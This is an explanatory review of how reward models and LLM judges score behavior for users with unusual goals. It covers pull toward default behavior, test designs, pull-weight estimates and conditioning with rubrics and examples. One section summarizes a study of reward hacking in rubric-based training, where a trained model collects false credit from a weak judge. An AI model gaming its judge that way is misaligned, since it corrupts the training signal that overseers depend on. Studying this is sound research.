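A judge's overall agreement with clinicians can hide failures on particular criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining judges helped only a little. It recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion separately, since a judge that can tell whether the facts are complete may still misjudge whether a treatment is appropriate.

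Language models tend to be too lenient when they judge research. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), experts rated weak ideas harshly, while language models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found a similarly narrow range of ratings in three models' reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Human ratings distinguished the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but none of the models' ratings did.

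A reward is less informative when its scores fall in a narrow range. Suppose an expert rates two research plans 9 and 2, and a judge's average ratings for them are 7 and 6.5. If each of the judge's ratings has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the judge will rank the worse plan higher 36% of the time. This weakens the expert's training signal, but it doesn't pull toward typical behavior, because the errors are as likely to raise a rating as to lower it.

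*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared human reviews of 1,441 machine-learning papers with reviews by GPT-5-mini. People put more emphasis on novelty and clarity, while the model put more on empirical rigor and implementation. An agent trained on that model's scores might learn to propose safe, well-tested projects to a scientist who wanted original ones. This is an inference, since the study only compared reviews and did not train an agent on them.

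### Sound choices that judges mark down

Disagreement between experts is a useful test because both sides can be competent. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All the graders had the same question, official grading rules and model answer. The models and the examiners gave similar grades on most answers.

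The examiners disagreed on three answers. Each answer reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, three fell in between, and one came close to the strict examiner's grades but didn't match them consistently. The three models that the researchers studied most closely flagged the missing section every time, so they hadn't overlooked it.

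Three answers and one dissenting examiner are weak evidence, and we can infer little from a two-to-one vote about what most Thai examiners would do. Still, the study identifies a way designers could build in the majority's view by accident. They often choose the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts. A judge that shared the strict examiner's view would agree less with the panel's average, so designers using this method would reject it even though that view is legitimate.

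Grading studies give more direct examples of valid work losing points, though the work comes from students. In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), an AI system graded engineering answers with a list of yes-or-no questions. Valid but unusual methods that the question writers hadn't anticipated accounted for 13.2% of the grading discrepancies. The questions followed the solution taught in lectures, so the grader couldn't recognize correct reasoning that used another method. In a different case, a student proved that a signal repeats, but the grader took off points because the equation had a minus sign where the usual form has a plus, although both forms express the same repetition.

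Such errors come partly from the rubric, and a better one can help. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) pairs a point-by-point rubric with a flexible one that gives credit for uncommon but valid approaches. Although the instructions discouraged penalties for style, the model still sometimes took off points for unconventional presentation in solutions it had identified as correct.

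Neither grading study measures how much more often unconventional work loses points than conventional work of the same quality. Researchers could test this by collecting pairs of choices that specialists rate as equally good, one standard and one unusual, and comparing a scorer's ratings of the two. A surgeon's uncommon but well-supported technique would be a good example of the unusual choice. Until someone runs such a test with experienced professionals, the specific penalty for unconventional expertise remains mostly an inference.

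### From scoring errors to trained models

Most of the losses described so far are in how reward models score responses. The best evidence that they carry over into trained language models comes from the work on culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models that were more accurate on the cultural test produced language models that did better on other cultural tasks, and accuracy on the test explained more than 60% of the variation in the results.

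Yuan and colleagues found a much larger effect with a general reward model. After they used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, its score on CultureForest fell from 56.2 to 24.0. Its scores on two other cultural tests rose, however, so the training didn't simply erase its cultural knowledge. The model may have picked up a style of answering that CultureForest penalizes. Training with their own cultural reward model instead raised the CultureForest score slightly, from 56.2 to 57.6. Both studies trained models to answer questions, not agents that act over many steps.

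We can still only infer that trained agents serve people with rare preferences worse, and how much worse depends on which choices the scorer gets wrong. Suppose a scorer matches a user's choices 57% of the time, about the rate for the minority on PersonalLLM. If its errors are random, an agent could still learn what she wants, as it could from a noisy judge of the 60% rule. But if she agrees with the majority on 57% of choices and the scorer always follows the majority, the agent will learn the wrong behavior for the other 43%, and more training will only make that behavior more consistent.

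## Testing a scorer on unusual goals before training

A designer can check a scorer for one-sided errors before training an agent, because the scorer can judge written descriptions of behavior that no agent has produced. Scoring a few hundred descriptions takes far less computation than a training run. A scorer that consistently approves of the wrong behavior in these descriptions will probably reward it in training too, although a good result doesn't guarantee a good agent.

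### Recording the default

The designer first runs the scorer with no goal in the prompt. For each offer from 0 to 100%, the designer writes one description in which the negotiator accepts and one in which it refuses. A judge picks the better description, while a reward model scores both. The scorer will probably favor refusing low offers and accepting high ones. Suppose the switch point, the offer at which its verdicts are evenly split, is 40%.

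When the designer adds the user's goal, the rest of the prompt, including the description of the game, should stay the same. If the scorer's verdicts without a goal are close to random at every offer, as GPT-3's were in Kwon and colleagues' simple games, the scorer has no default that could explain its errors after the goal is added.

This baseline also identifies test items that a scorer can get right without using the goal. In one item from *Personalized RewardBench*, the user's criteria included communication with a supervisor. The reply that suited this user encouraged a proactive conversation. Because this is ordinary professional etiquette, a general reward model could choose that reply without any information about the user.

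### Building pairs that agree and conflict

The next step is to compare offers where the goal and the default give the same answer with offers where they differ. The two groups should be equally difficult to judge. An offer of 5% is easier to judge against a 60% minimum than an offer of 59%, so the designer should match offers by their distance from the stated minimum.

The test needs goals on both sides of the default. With a 60% minimum, the agent should refuse every offer where the goal and the default conflict, so a scorer that favors deals over refusals would look as if it were pulled toward the default. With a 20% minimum, the agent should accept every such offer, so the same bias would no longer look like a pull toward the default.

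| Stated minimum | Offers tested | Goal | Default | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41–59% | Refuse | Accept | Conflicting |
| 60% | 61–79% | Accept | Accept | Agreeing |
| 20% | 21–39% | Accept | Refuse | Conflicting |
| 20% | 1–19% | Refuse | Refuse | Agreeing |

A scorer biased toward deals will make extra errors in the first and last rows, one conflicting and one agreeing, while a scorer biased toward its default will make extra errors in the first and third rows.

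*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* shows why agreeing pairs are useful. Of the 4,200 pairs of answers in its test, 2,566 had one answer that was clearly better under the stated rule, and 289 had equal answers. Six judges, with reasoning turned off, got all of these right. On the other 1,345 pairs, the conflicting ones, the rule told the judges not to choose, but they chose anyway between 9% and 81% of the time. Their perfect scores on the other pairs show that they had not misunderstood the task or the answer format. Such pairs also catch a judge that passes the conflicting ones by never choosing. With reasoning on, judges broke the rule twice in 9,720 verdicts on conflicting pairs and still got every agreeing pair right.

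The designer should present each pair in both orders, because a test in one order can miss the effect of position. One of the six judges, Mistral-Small-24B, broke the rule on 119 conflicts in the original order and on 129 in the reverse order, but never on the same conflict in both. It picked a winner only when the answer that met more criteria also came first.

The same test also separated the judges' ability to apply a rule from their ability to read the answers. The judges made no mistakes on clear winners when the prompt listed which answer met each criterion. When they had to work this out from the answers, their accuracy on these cases fell to between 44.6% and 75.3%. For the negotiator, the designer could first give the scorer only the facts ("offer 55%, agent refused") and then a full transcript. A scorer that handles the facts well but the transcript badly has trouble reading the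 negotiation, so its errors on the transcript are weak evidence of a pull toward typical behavior.

For style preferences, real votes can supply the conflicting pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set made from public comparisons of chatbots. It contains pairs in which the person preferred the shorter reply, and the other reply was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The designer would still need matching pairs in which the person preferred the longer reply.

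The correct answers should come from the user or from her explicit rule. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* also used data in which people rated replies on separate criteria and then gave an overall verdict. A fixed rule applied to a person's own ratings contradicted that person's verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the researchers substituted the average of other people's ratings, it did so in 28.8%. Substituting one other person's ratings produced a similar gap, so averaging wasn't the cause. A panel's labels could therefore make an accurate scorer look wrong about this user.

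Finally, each goal needs several wordings. "Only take deals where I keep at least 60%" and "walk away if the other side would get more than 40%" mean the same thing, but the second requires a subtraction and makes it easier to confuse the two sides' shares. If the switch point is 59% with the first wording and 45% with the second, the average of 52% would suggest a moderate pull, but the scorer more likely misread one of the sentences.

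### Estimating the pull weight

Suppose one scorer is right on 95% of the agreeing pairs and 70% of the conflicting pairs, which suggests a pull toward typical behavior. Another scorer is right on 80% of both, so it is probably just noisy. With equal numbers of each type, their overall accuracies are 82.5% and 80%. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the first scorer, although the second could well train the better negotiator.

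These two accuracies also give an estimate of the pull weight. Suppose the scorer applies the default in place of the stated goal on a share w of pairs, and otherwise makes slips at the same rate everywhere. If A is its accuracy on agreeing pairs and C its accuracy on conflicting ones, then

C = (1 − w) × A + w × (1 − A)

The last term is there because a scorer that applies the default to a conflicting pair is right only if it also slips. Solving for w gives

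w = (A − C) / (2A − 1)

For the first scorer, w is 0.25/0.90, or 0.28, and for the second it is 0. The formula works for goals without a number, such as "stubborn", but it becomes unreliable when A is close to 50%, because we can learn little about the hard pairs from a scorer that is guessing on the easy ones.

When the goal is a number, the switch points give a more direct estimate. Suppose the scorer switches at 40% with no goal and at 52% when told to refuse anything under 60%. Then

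w = (60 − 52) / (60 − 40) = 0.4

The scorer's cutoff is two-fifths of the way from the stated minimum to its default, so an agent trained with it would accept offers as low as 52%. If the scorer makes no other errors, it is wrong only on offers from 52% to 60%, which make up 40% of the conflicting range. A is then 1 and C is 0.6, so the accuracy formula also gives a w of 0.4.

But a switch point of 52% could also come from a scorer that follows the goal and lowers every threshold by 8 points because it likes deals. The 20% goal separates the two explanations, because only pull narrows the gap between the two thresholds:

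w = 1 − (gap between scored switch points) / (gap between stated minimums)

If the lower threshold rises to 28%, w is 1 − (52 − 28)/40, or 0.4. If it falls to 12%, w is 1 − (52 − 12)/40, or 0, and the scorer just has a general lean toward accepting deals. If it stays at 20%, w is 0.2, and a general lean of 4 points toward accepting would account for the rest. The designer would then have to correct both the pull and the lean. Rubrics and examples may reduce the pull, but the lean needs a correction in the same direction for every user.

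### How many pairs the test needs

The number depends on how large a difference the designer wants to detect. For two groups of n independent pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√[(A(1 − A) + C(1 − C)) / n]

With accuracies of 95% and 70% and 100 pairs in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the 25-point gap runs from roughly 15 to 35. The table shows how many pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level.

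| Accuracy on agreeing pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs | Pairs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | About 35 |
| 90% | 80% | About 200 |
| 90% | 85% | About 700 |

A couple of hundred pairs of each type is a reasonable starting point. The 1,345 conflicts in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gave 95% intervals of about 2 percentage points either way. The researchers calculated these by resampling the 700 underlying tasks, because pairs built from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Likewise, in the negotiator's test, ten wordings of the goal paired with one offer provide less information than ten separate offers.

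Estimates from switch points are less precise when the goal is closer to the default. If each switch point has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the pull weight of 0.4 extends about 0.2 either way. Had the designer tested a stated minimum of 45%, only 5 points from the default, the interval would extend more than 0.8 either way, too wide to be useful. However many offers the designer tests, two goals can't establish how the scorer treats unusual goals in general, which would take a sample of many goals.

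### What RMGAP measures

The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measures whether scorers rank replies differently when the request changes. It has 1,097 test items across chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four replies to the same request in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a new request for each reply, describing a situation that the reply suited best, and two paraphrases of that new request.

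One item concerns the definition of armed robbery. Someone preparing legal documents should get a short, formal definition, while someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers should get a long, chatty explanation. Both replies would acceptably answer "what is armed robbery?", so the scorer has to use the rest of the request to choose between them.

Zhou and Li tested 24 scorers, some of which were the same language model with different scoring methods. Two scorers led on accuracy.

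| Measure | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B, ranking all four replies | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the right reply from two | 69.97% | 69.77% | 50% |
| Picks the right reply from four | 49.16% | 49.27% | 25% |
| Ranks all four the same way for three wordings | 57.95% | 16.34% | 0.2% |

The first is a small reward model that scores each reply, and the second is a much larger general model used as a judge. They are almost equally accurate, but the judge's ranking usually changed when the wording did. This matters for training because a user typically writes the goal once, and the scorer applies that wording to every episode. Consistency is a poor measure on its own, though, because a scorer that ignored the request completely would rank the replies identically every time and score 100%. Two chatbots that Zhou and Li used as reward models were about as consistent as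 Skywork, at 56% and 59%, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%.

Low accuracy on RMGAP doesn't by itself show pull, because a scorer pulled entirely toward a default reply has the same average accuracy as one that chooses at random and has no pull. Suppose a scorer compares replies X and Y twice, once for a request that suits X and once for a request that suits Y. If it always prefers X, it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy is 50%. If it always prefers the same one of four replies, each suited to a different request, its accuracy is 25%. Choosing at random gives the same averages.

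Pairwise accuracy below 50% isn't evidence of pull either, because RMGAP counts a tie as an error. A judge that gives whole-number ratings to good replies will produce many ties. Llama-3.1-8B, asked to rate each reply from 1 to 10, had an accuracy of 30%.

Zhou and Li don't report the direction of the errors. They could find it by first scoring the four replies with the original request, which has no style preference. The highest-scoring reply is the scorer's default, and it is the wrong choice for three of the four tailored requests. Each of those three requests has three wrong replies, so a scorer making random errors on them would choose the default in about a third of those errors. A much higher share would show a pull toward the default.

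Some of the errors may come from the design. The requests imply a style through a situation instead of naming it, so a scorer could miss the style without preferring its own default. The judges' instructions also listed relevance, factual accuracy and helpfulness as criteria, but not matching the user's preferred style. A judge told to refuse anything under 60% has a much clearer instruction. The results include no human score, so it is hard to tell how far 49% is below what a careful reader would score.

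### When people disagree about the right score

Another way to test scorers is to check whether they do worse where people's tastes differ. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of replies to 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each of 750 replies was rated from 1 to 5 by 25 people, and each of 500 pairs of replies was compared by 25 people.

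The researchers then compared the average human rating of each reply with scores from six reward models and four judge setups. They also tested 56 language models, scoring each reply by the probability the model gave it. Across all replies, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for judges. To find the most disputed replies, the researchers first used entropy, which is high when ratings are spread evenly across the scale. Correlations generally fell on these replies, but results varied when an appendix repeated the analysis with other measures of disagreement.

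| Measure of disagreement | Scorers | All 750 replies | 120 most disputed | 60 most disputed | 30 most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Reward models | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Entropy | Judges | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Share of people outside the largest group | Reward models | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Share of people outside the largest group | Judges | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

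Jiang and colleagues describe their finding as consistent across measures, but the drop for reward models disappears under the second measure. The most dramatic figures are the least certain, because a correlation based on 30 replies has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 either way.

Disagreement lowers the correlation that any scorer can reach, so even a reliable drop wouldn't show that scorers handle disputed replies worse. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average is close to 3. The most disputed replies therefore tend to have similar averages, which leaves few real differences for a scorer to detect. Their averages are also less precise, because the ratings vary more.

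An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the true average ratings of all replies have a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual ratings of a reply have a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 ratings then has a standard error of 1/5, or 0.2. A perfect scorer, one that knew every true average, would have a correlation with the measured averages of

0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.93

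Suppose the true averages for disputed replies have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, so the standard error is 0.28. The perfect scorer's correlation falls to 0.58. An imperfect scorer whose random error has a standard deviation of 1.3 on every reply has a correlation of 0.33 overall and 0.09 on the disputed replies, although it is equally accurate on both.

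Evidence from software engineering supports the same conclusion. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed three sets of human ratings. They compared each judge with a held-out person, whose ratings they scored against the median of the other raters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

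When GPT-4-turbo judged whether summaries of Java code covered the right content, its agreement with people fell from 0.58 overall to 0.45 on the most disputed summaries. The held-out person's agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.02. As in *Artificial Hivemind*, the model did worse on disputed items, but it seemed to do better than people on them.

That lead was misleading too. He and colleagues chose the disputed items because the raters disagreed on them, which guaranteed low agreement among those raters, and they didn't use the judge's scores in choosing. When they put a person in the judge's place and chose disputed items using only the remaining raters, that person seemed to have a similar lead. Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out person on every criterion, though the gap was small on one and uncertain on another. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1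 Pro and GPT-5.5 didn't consistently improve on those older judges.

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had found the same illusion with randomly assigned labels. If two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, a random third label must match one of them, so it looks no worse than they do. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for items where people agree and items where they don't. They also point out that measures of agreement between raters account for random errors but aren't designed to detect consistent ones, which are the kind that a pull toward typical behavior produces.

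Researchers could apply these checks to *Artificial Hivemind*, which has 25 ratings per reply. They could use 12 people's ratings to find the disputed replies and the other 13 to measure agreement, then compare each scorer with a held-out person from the second group. The result would still be weak evidence about unusual goals. The raters judged overall quality and nobody stated a goal, so a scorer can match the average rating poorly without ignoring anything a user asked for.

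A test with an explicit rule mostly avoids the problem. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 replies, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967, so human disagreement is unlikely to explain large errors by a judge. People who know the 60% rule should agree at least as closely that the negotiator must refuse 55%. If a scorer approves of accepting 55%, the designer can count that as the scorer's error.

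## Conditioning the scorer with rubrics, examples and personas

Suppose the test shows that a judge told to refuse anything under 60% starts accepting at 52%. The designer can try to close the gap by conditioning the judge, which means giving it more information about this user. This could be written criteria, labeled examples, a record of her past choices, a description of her, or her answers to questions. Nearly all tests of these methods measure scorers, and only a few also use the scores to train a model.

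### Written criteria

Asked why the sky is blue, a chatbot could explain how light scatters or talk about a flashlight. Neither answer is better until the judge knows whether a scientist or a five-year-old is asking. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, therefore split judging into two steps: find the context, then compare the answers in that context. They prove a limit on the total error. Let D be the true difference in value between two behaviors for this user, S the difference a scorer reports when it has the right context, and S′ the difference it reports with the context it assumed. Then

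|D − S′| ≤ |D − S| + |S − S′|

Suppose refusing 55% is really worth 2 points more than accepting it. A scorer given the 60% rule estimates the difference at 1.5, and one that scores for an ordinary user estimates it at −1. Of the second scorer's 3-point error, writing the rule down can remove only the 2.5 points that come from the wrong context. The other 0.5 comes from poor judging.

To measure the judging error, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers, along with two criteria that each favor a different answer. In one pair, both essays defend pineapple on pizza. The first is better if the user wants nutritional and historical facts, and the second if she wants the economic impact. Scorers that received no criterion were right about 50% of the time, as the design guarantees. The table shows the scorers' accuracy in percent when they received either a one-sentence criterion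 or a story about the user's situation.

| Scorer | Criterion | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral reward model, trained further on such reversals | 98.5 | 96.2 |

People agreed with the intended answers at least 95% of the time in both formats, so the stories contained enough information, but the untrained scorers made less use of it. An instruction such as "Refuse anything under 60%" should therefore work better than a paragraph about a user who is tired of low offers.

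The scorers did much worse when a criterion contradicted ordinary good sense. Pitis and colleagues told them to look for bad examples and rate poor answers higher. On real comparisons from a chatbot website, the Mistral model agreed with people's choices 77.6% of the time without this instruction. Following the instruction fully would have reversed its judgments and lowered agreement to 22.4%, but agreement fell only to 64.8%, which gives a pull weight of roughly 0.77. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0% to 39.3%, which gives a pull weight of 0.26.

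Those scorers are now outdated, but stronger judges still showed a smaller pull a year later. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) began with 10,794 comparisons in which real users had mostly picked a favorite of two answers to a subjective or creative request. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote criteria that would favor one answer and criteria that would favor the other. The researchers then trained customizable reward models that take these criteria as input. The last column of the table shows the results of replacing some of the criteria for the rejected answer with opposing criteria.

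| Scorer | Criteria favor the user's pick | Criteria favor the rejected answer | Rejected answer, with some contrary criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 78.6 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a customizable reward model | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.5 |

Without criteria, seven ordinary reward models matched the users' picks only 59% to 68% of the time on the same topics. Criteria helped a lot, but the prompted judges still did better when the criteria agreed with people's actual choices. Treating the first two columns as agreeing and conflicting pairs gives a pull weight of 0.07 for GPT-4.1, 0.13 for Gemini and about 0 for the trained model. The judges' true figures are probably higher. Qwen3-4B, for example, matched the users' picks only 59.5% of the time without criteria, so many of the "conflicting" pairs didn't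 conflict with its own default.

The trained model's 97.5% accuracy shows that the conflicting pairs were answerable. But it had the advantage of learning from thousands of criteria that GPT-4o had written in the same way, after reading both answers. The 60% user has to write her criteria before the agent has done anything. The model also needed to read the two answers together, and when Jia and colleagues trained it to score each one separately, its average accuracy on the topic tests was 71.1% instead of 95.6%. An ordinary reward scores one episode at a time, so a designer who wants the higher accuracy would have to collect comparisons, as Klissarov and colleagues did for NetHack.

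### Training on rubric scores

Once a rubric becomes a reward, training pushes the model toward the easiest way to satisfy it, which sometimes works well. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small language model on 80% of 402 requests, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. On the remaining requests, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the answers became a third shorter. The paper used those same requests to choose the best version of the model, so the result probably slightly overstates the gain.

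In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, all three rejected 39% of those the weak judge had marked at the start and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

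The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. About 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion. Another 35% rewarded something the answer never stated, and 29% rewarded a loose match with the topic. A judge could make the first mistake with a criterion such as "refuses 55% and makes no counteroffer", because an agent that accepts 55% also makes no counteroffer. A judge could make the third with "Holds out for her share", because an agent could talk about holding out and then accept.

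A better judge didn't fix omissions in the rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who rated overall quality without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. For an unusual goal, some of this disagreement would be welcome, because a judge without the rubric applies its own default standard, but the loss of accuracy would still be a problem.

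When a model expands a user's one sentence into ten criteria, it adds nine of its own. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes general principles as a prior over possible criteria, from which the model draws specific ones. The nine added criteria are therefore likely to be things most people want. The last column of Jia and colleagues' results shows how much a few contrary criteria can hurt.

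### A few examples

Some people can't state their rule but can give examples of it. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that tidied rooms according to one person's habits. In one example, the user put a yellow shirt and white socks in a drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in a closet. When asked to place new clothes directly from these examples, a version of GPT-3 put black socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet, as if the user were separating socks from shirts. When asked to summarize the examples first, it wrote that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, then placed the new items correctly.

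The researchers tested this on 96 scenarios, with two examples for each drawer, shelf or other container.

| Information given to the language model | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| None, only common sense | 45.6% |
| Examples | 78.5% |
| Examples, which the model summarizes first | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

With examples alone, TidyBot's model generally placed objects sensibly but didn't always match the user's habits, which is consistent with a pull toward typical behavior. The model chose actions instead of scoring them, but a judge can summarize examples in the same way before grading. The user can easily check the summary and correct a sentence such as "refuse offers below half" instead of labeling more offers. Kwon and colleagues found that attaching a short explanation to each example can also help.

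Examples reveal an unusual goal only if they come from the range where it conflicts with the default. Suppose one user in 50 has a minimum of 60%, the rest have a minimum of 40%, and people label examples correctly 95% of the time. If a user refuses an example at 20% and accepts one at 75%, each label is equally probable under either minimum. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the chance that her minimum is 60% at 2%, and a hundred more such labels would not change it.

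A 60% user is 19 times as likely as a 40% user to refuse 50% (0.95/0.05). One such refusal raises the chance that the user is a 60% user from 2% to 28%. A second refusal between 40% and 60% raises it to 88%, and a third to 99%. Three well-chosen examples are therefore stronger evidence than any number of easy ones. Users who pick their own examples may well choose easy ones, because those are clearest to them.

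Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, ran into the same problem when they built a reward model that learns about a user from a few comparisons. One network turns her comparisons into a short list of numbers that represents her preferences, and a second uses those numbers to score a behavior for her. In one test, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. An ordinary reward model got 94.9% of all comparisons right but only 63.3% of the disputed ones, while the new model got all of them right. For another dataset, the researchers removed comparisons on which all users agreed, because these don't help distinguish one user from another.

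The researchers also trained agents, which few other studies of conditioning have done. In a simulated maze, users wanted the agent to go to different places. An ordinary reward model averaged their preferences, and the agent trained on it went to the wrong place. With variational preference learning, the agent reached each user's goal about as reliably as one that knew the goal in advance. The reward model was a small network rather than a language model, and the users were simulated.

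Real users' choices have proved harder to predict. *P-GenRM* retested variational preference learning on choices by real chatbot users, using an 8-billion-parameter model. It predicted about 58% of choices correctly on each of two datasets, while an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices got 67% and 63%. Like the priors in inverse reward design, variational preference learning may also miss a goal that nobody in its training data had.

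### Past choices

Someone who has already used a system may not need to label anything, because her past choices can serve as examples. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five invented users. GPT-4 Turbo played each user and chose between answers, then wrote a profile of that user from a small sample of the choices. The reward model trained on reversals used the profile to predict the remaining choices. The table gives the reward model's accuracy in percent.

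| User | No profile | Profile from 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 31.3 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 51.2 | 67.8 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.2 |

Users 3 and 4 gained the most. Their preferences were unusual by this scorer's standards, since its default was wrong about them more often than right. With 32 choices, the profile delivered about 90% of the improvement that the true profile did. But the conditions were favorable, because every pair in the dataset had a case for each answer, so every choice gave information about the user. A real history of negotiations might contain mostly offers that anyone would refuse or accept.

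P-GenRM works from only three past choices, plus any preferences the user has stated. For each request, it writes a description of the user, derives a weighted rubric from that description and scores the answers. In training, the model first imitates worked examples of this process. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for ranking the user's preferred answer higher and up to 0.5 for covering their stated preferences in the process. Finally, it trains on a growing share of difficult cases.

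On the same two sets of real users' choices, the 8-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the ordinary reward model, by around five points on the first set and two on the second. On the first set, accuracy rose from 59.8% with one past choice to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, but a fourth did not raise it further (72.5%).

Test-time scaling improved these results further. The model writes several rubrics for the same user and averages their scores. It also scores the answers as if for several similar users, averages those scores and adds the two averages.

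| Rubrics for the user | Similar users | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Including rubrics from eight similar users gave almost no improvement over using 32 rubrics for the user herself, though it took less computation. Including sixteen similar users eliminated the gain. Using other people's rubrics is especially risky for someone with a rare goal, because the users most similar to her may not share it. If her own rubrics favor refusing a 55% offer by 1 point and theirs favor accepting it by 1.5, the sum favors accepting. For such a user, a designer should probably average over her own rubrics only.

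The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with P-GenRM's scores. Three other language models rated how well its answers suited each user. Its average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, while a model nearly nine times its size scored 3.16 without this training. This is evidence that training on personalized scores can change a model's answers, although the three raters could share the scorer's defaults.

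Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address those defaults in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*. Their system drafts criteria from a user's writing and, at the strictest setting, keeps only those that every sampled piece satisfies. It then learns to write rubrics that score the user's real text higher than imitations by other personalized models. For each imitation, the system multiplies both scores by a constant κ, which sets how strongly score differences count, and puts them through the Bradley-Terry formula. It then multiplies the results for all the imitations together.

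Suppose κ is 10 and there are two imitations. With a rubric that covers only clear writing, all three texts might score 0.9, so each factor is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. With a rubric that describes her habits, the imitations might score 0.5 while her own text stays at 0.9, and the product rises to 0.96. Training therefore favors criteria that distinguish her writing from good generic writing.

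The same approach could find a negotiator's rule by comparing her past decisions with a typical negotiator's. But the consistency check would count against a new rule. If she accepted 45% for years and decided last week to stop, her history supports the default, and only her own statement can correct it.

### Descriptions, and letting the judge abstain

A description takes the least effort if the designer already has one, but it often contains little that is relevant to the decision. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models a profile of a real person and asked which of two answers that person had preferred or given. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on conversations with chatbots and 63.5% on survey questions, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts, but one of the two answers in that set usually reflected something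 stated in the profile.

A lack of information explains much of this. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't tell you what she likes to drink. When Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the survey questions to people, the majority answer of three annotators was right 63.3% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4's 62.3%. In a small comparison of what to put in the description, *P-GenRM* found that demographic details raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 62.4% to 63.3%, while the user's own instructions about style raised it to 64.2%. The differences are small, but they fit Elle's finding that demographic prompts barely affected reward models.

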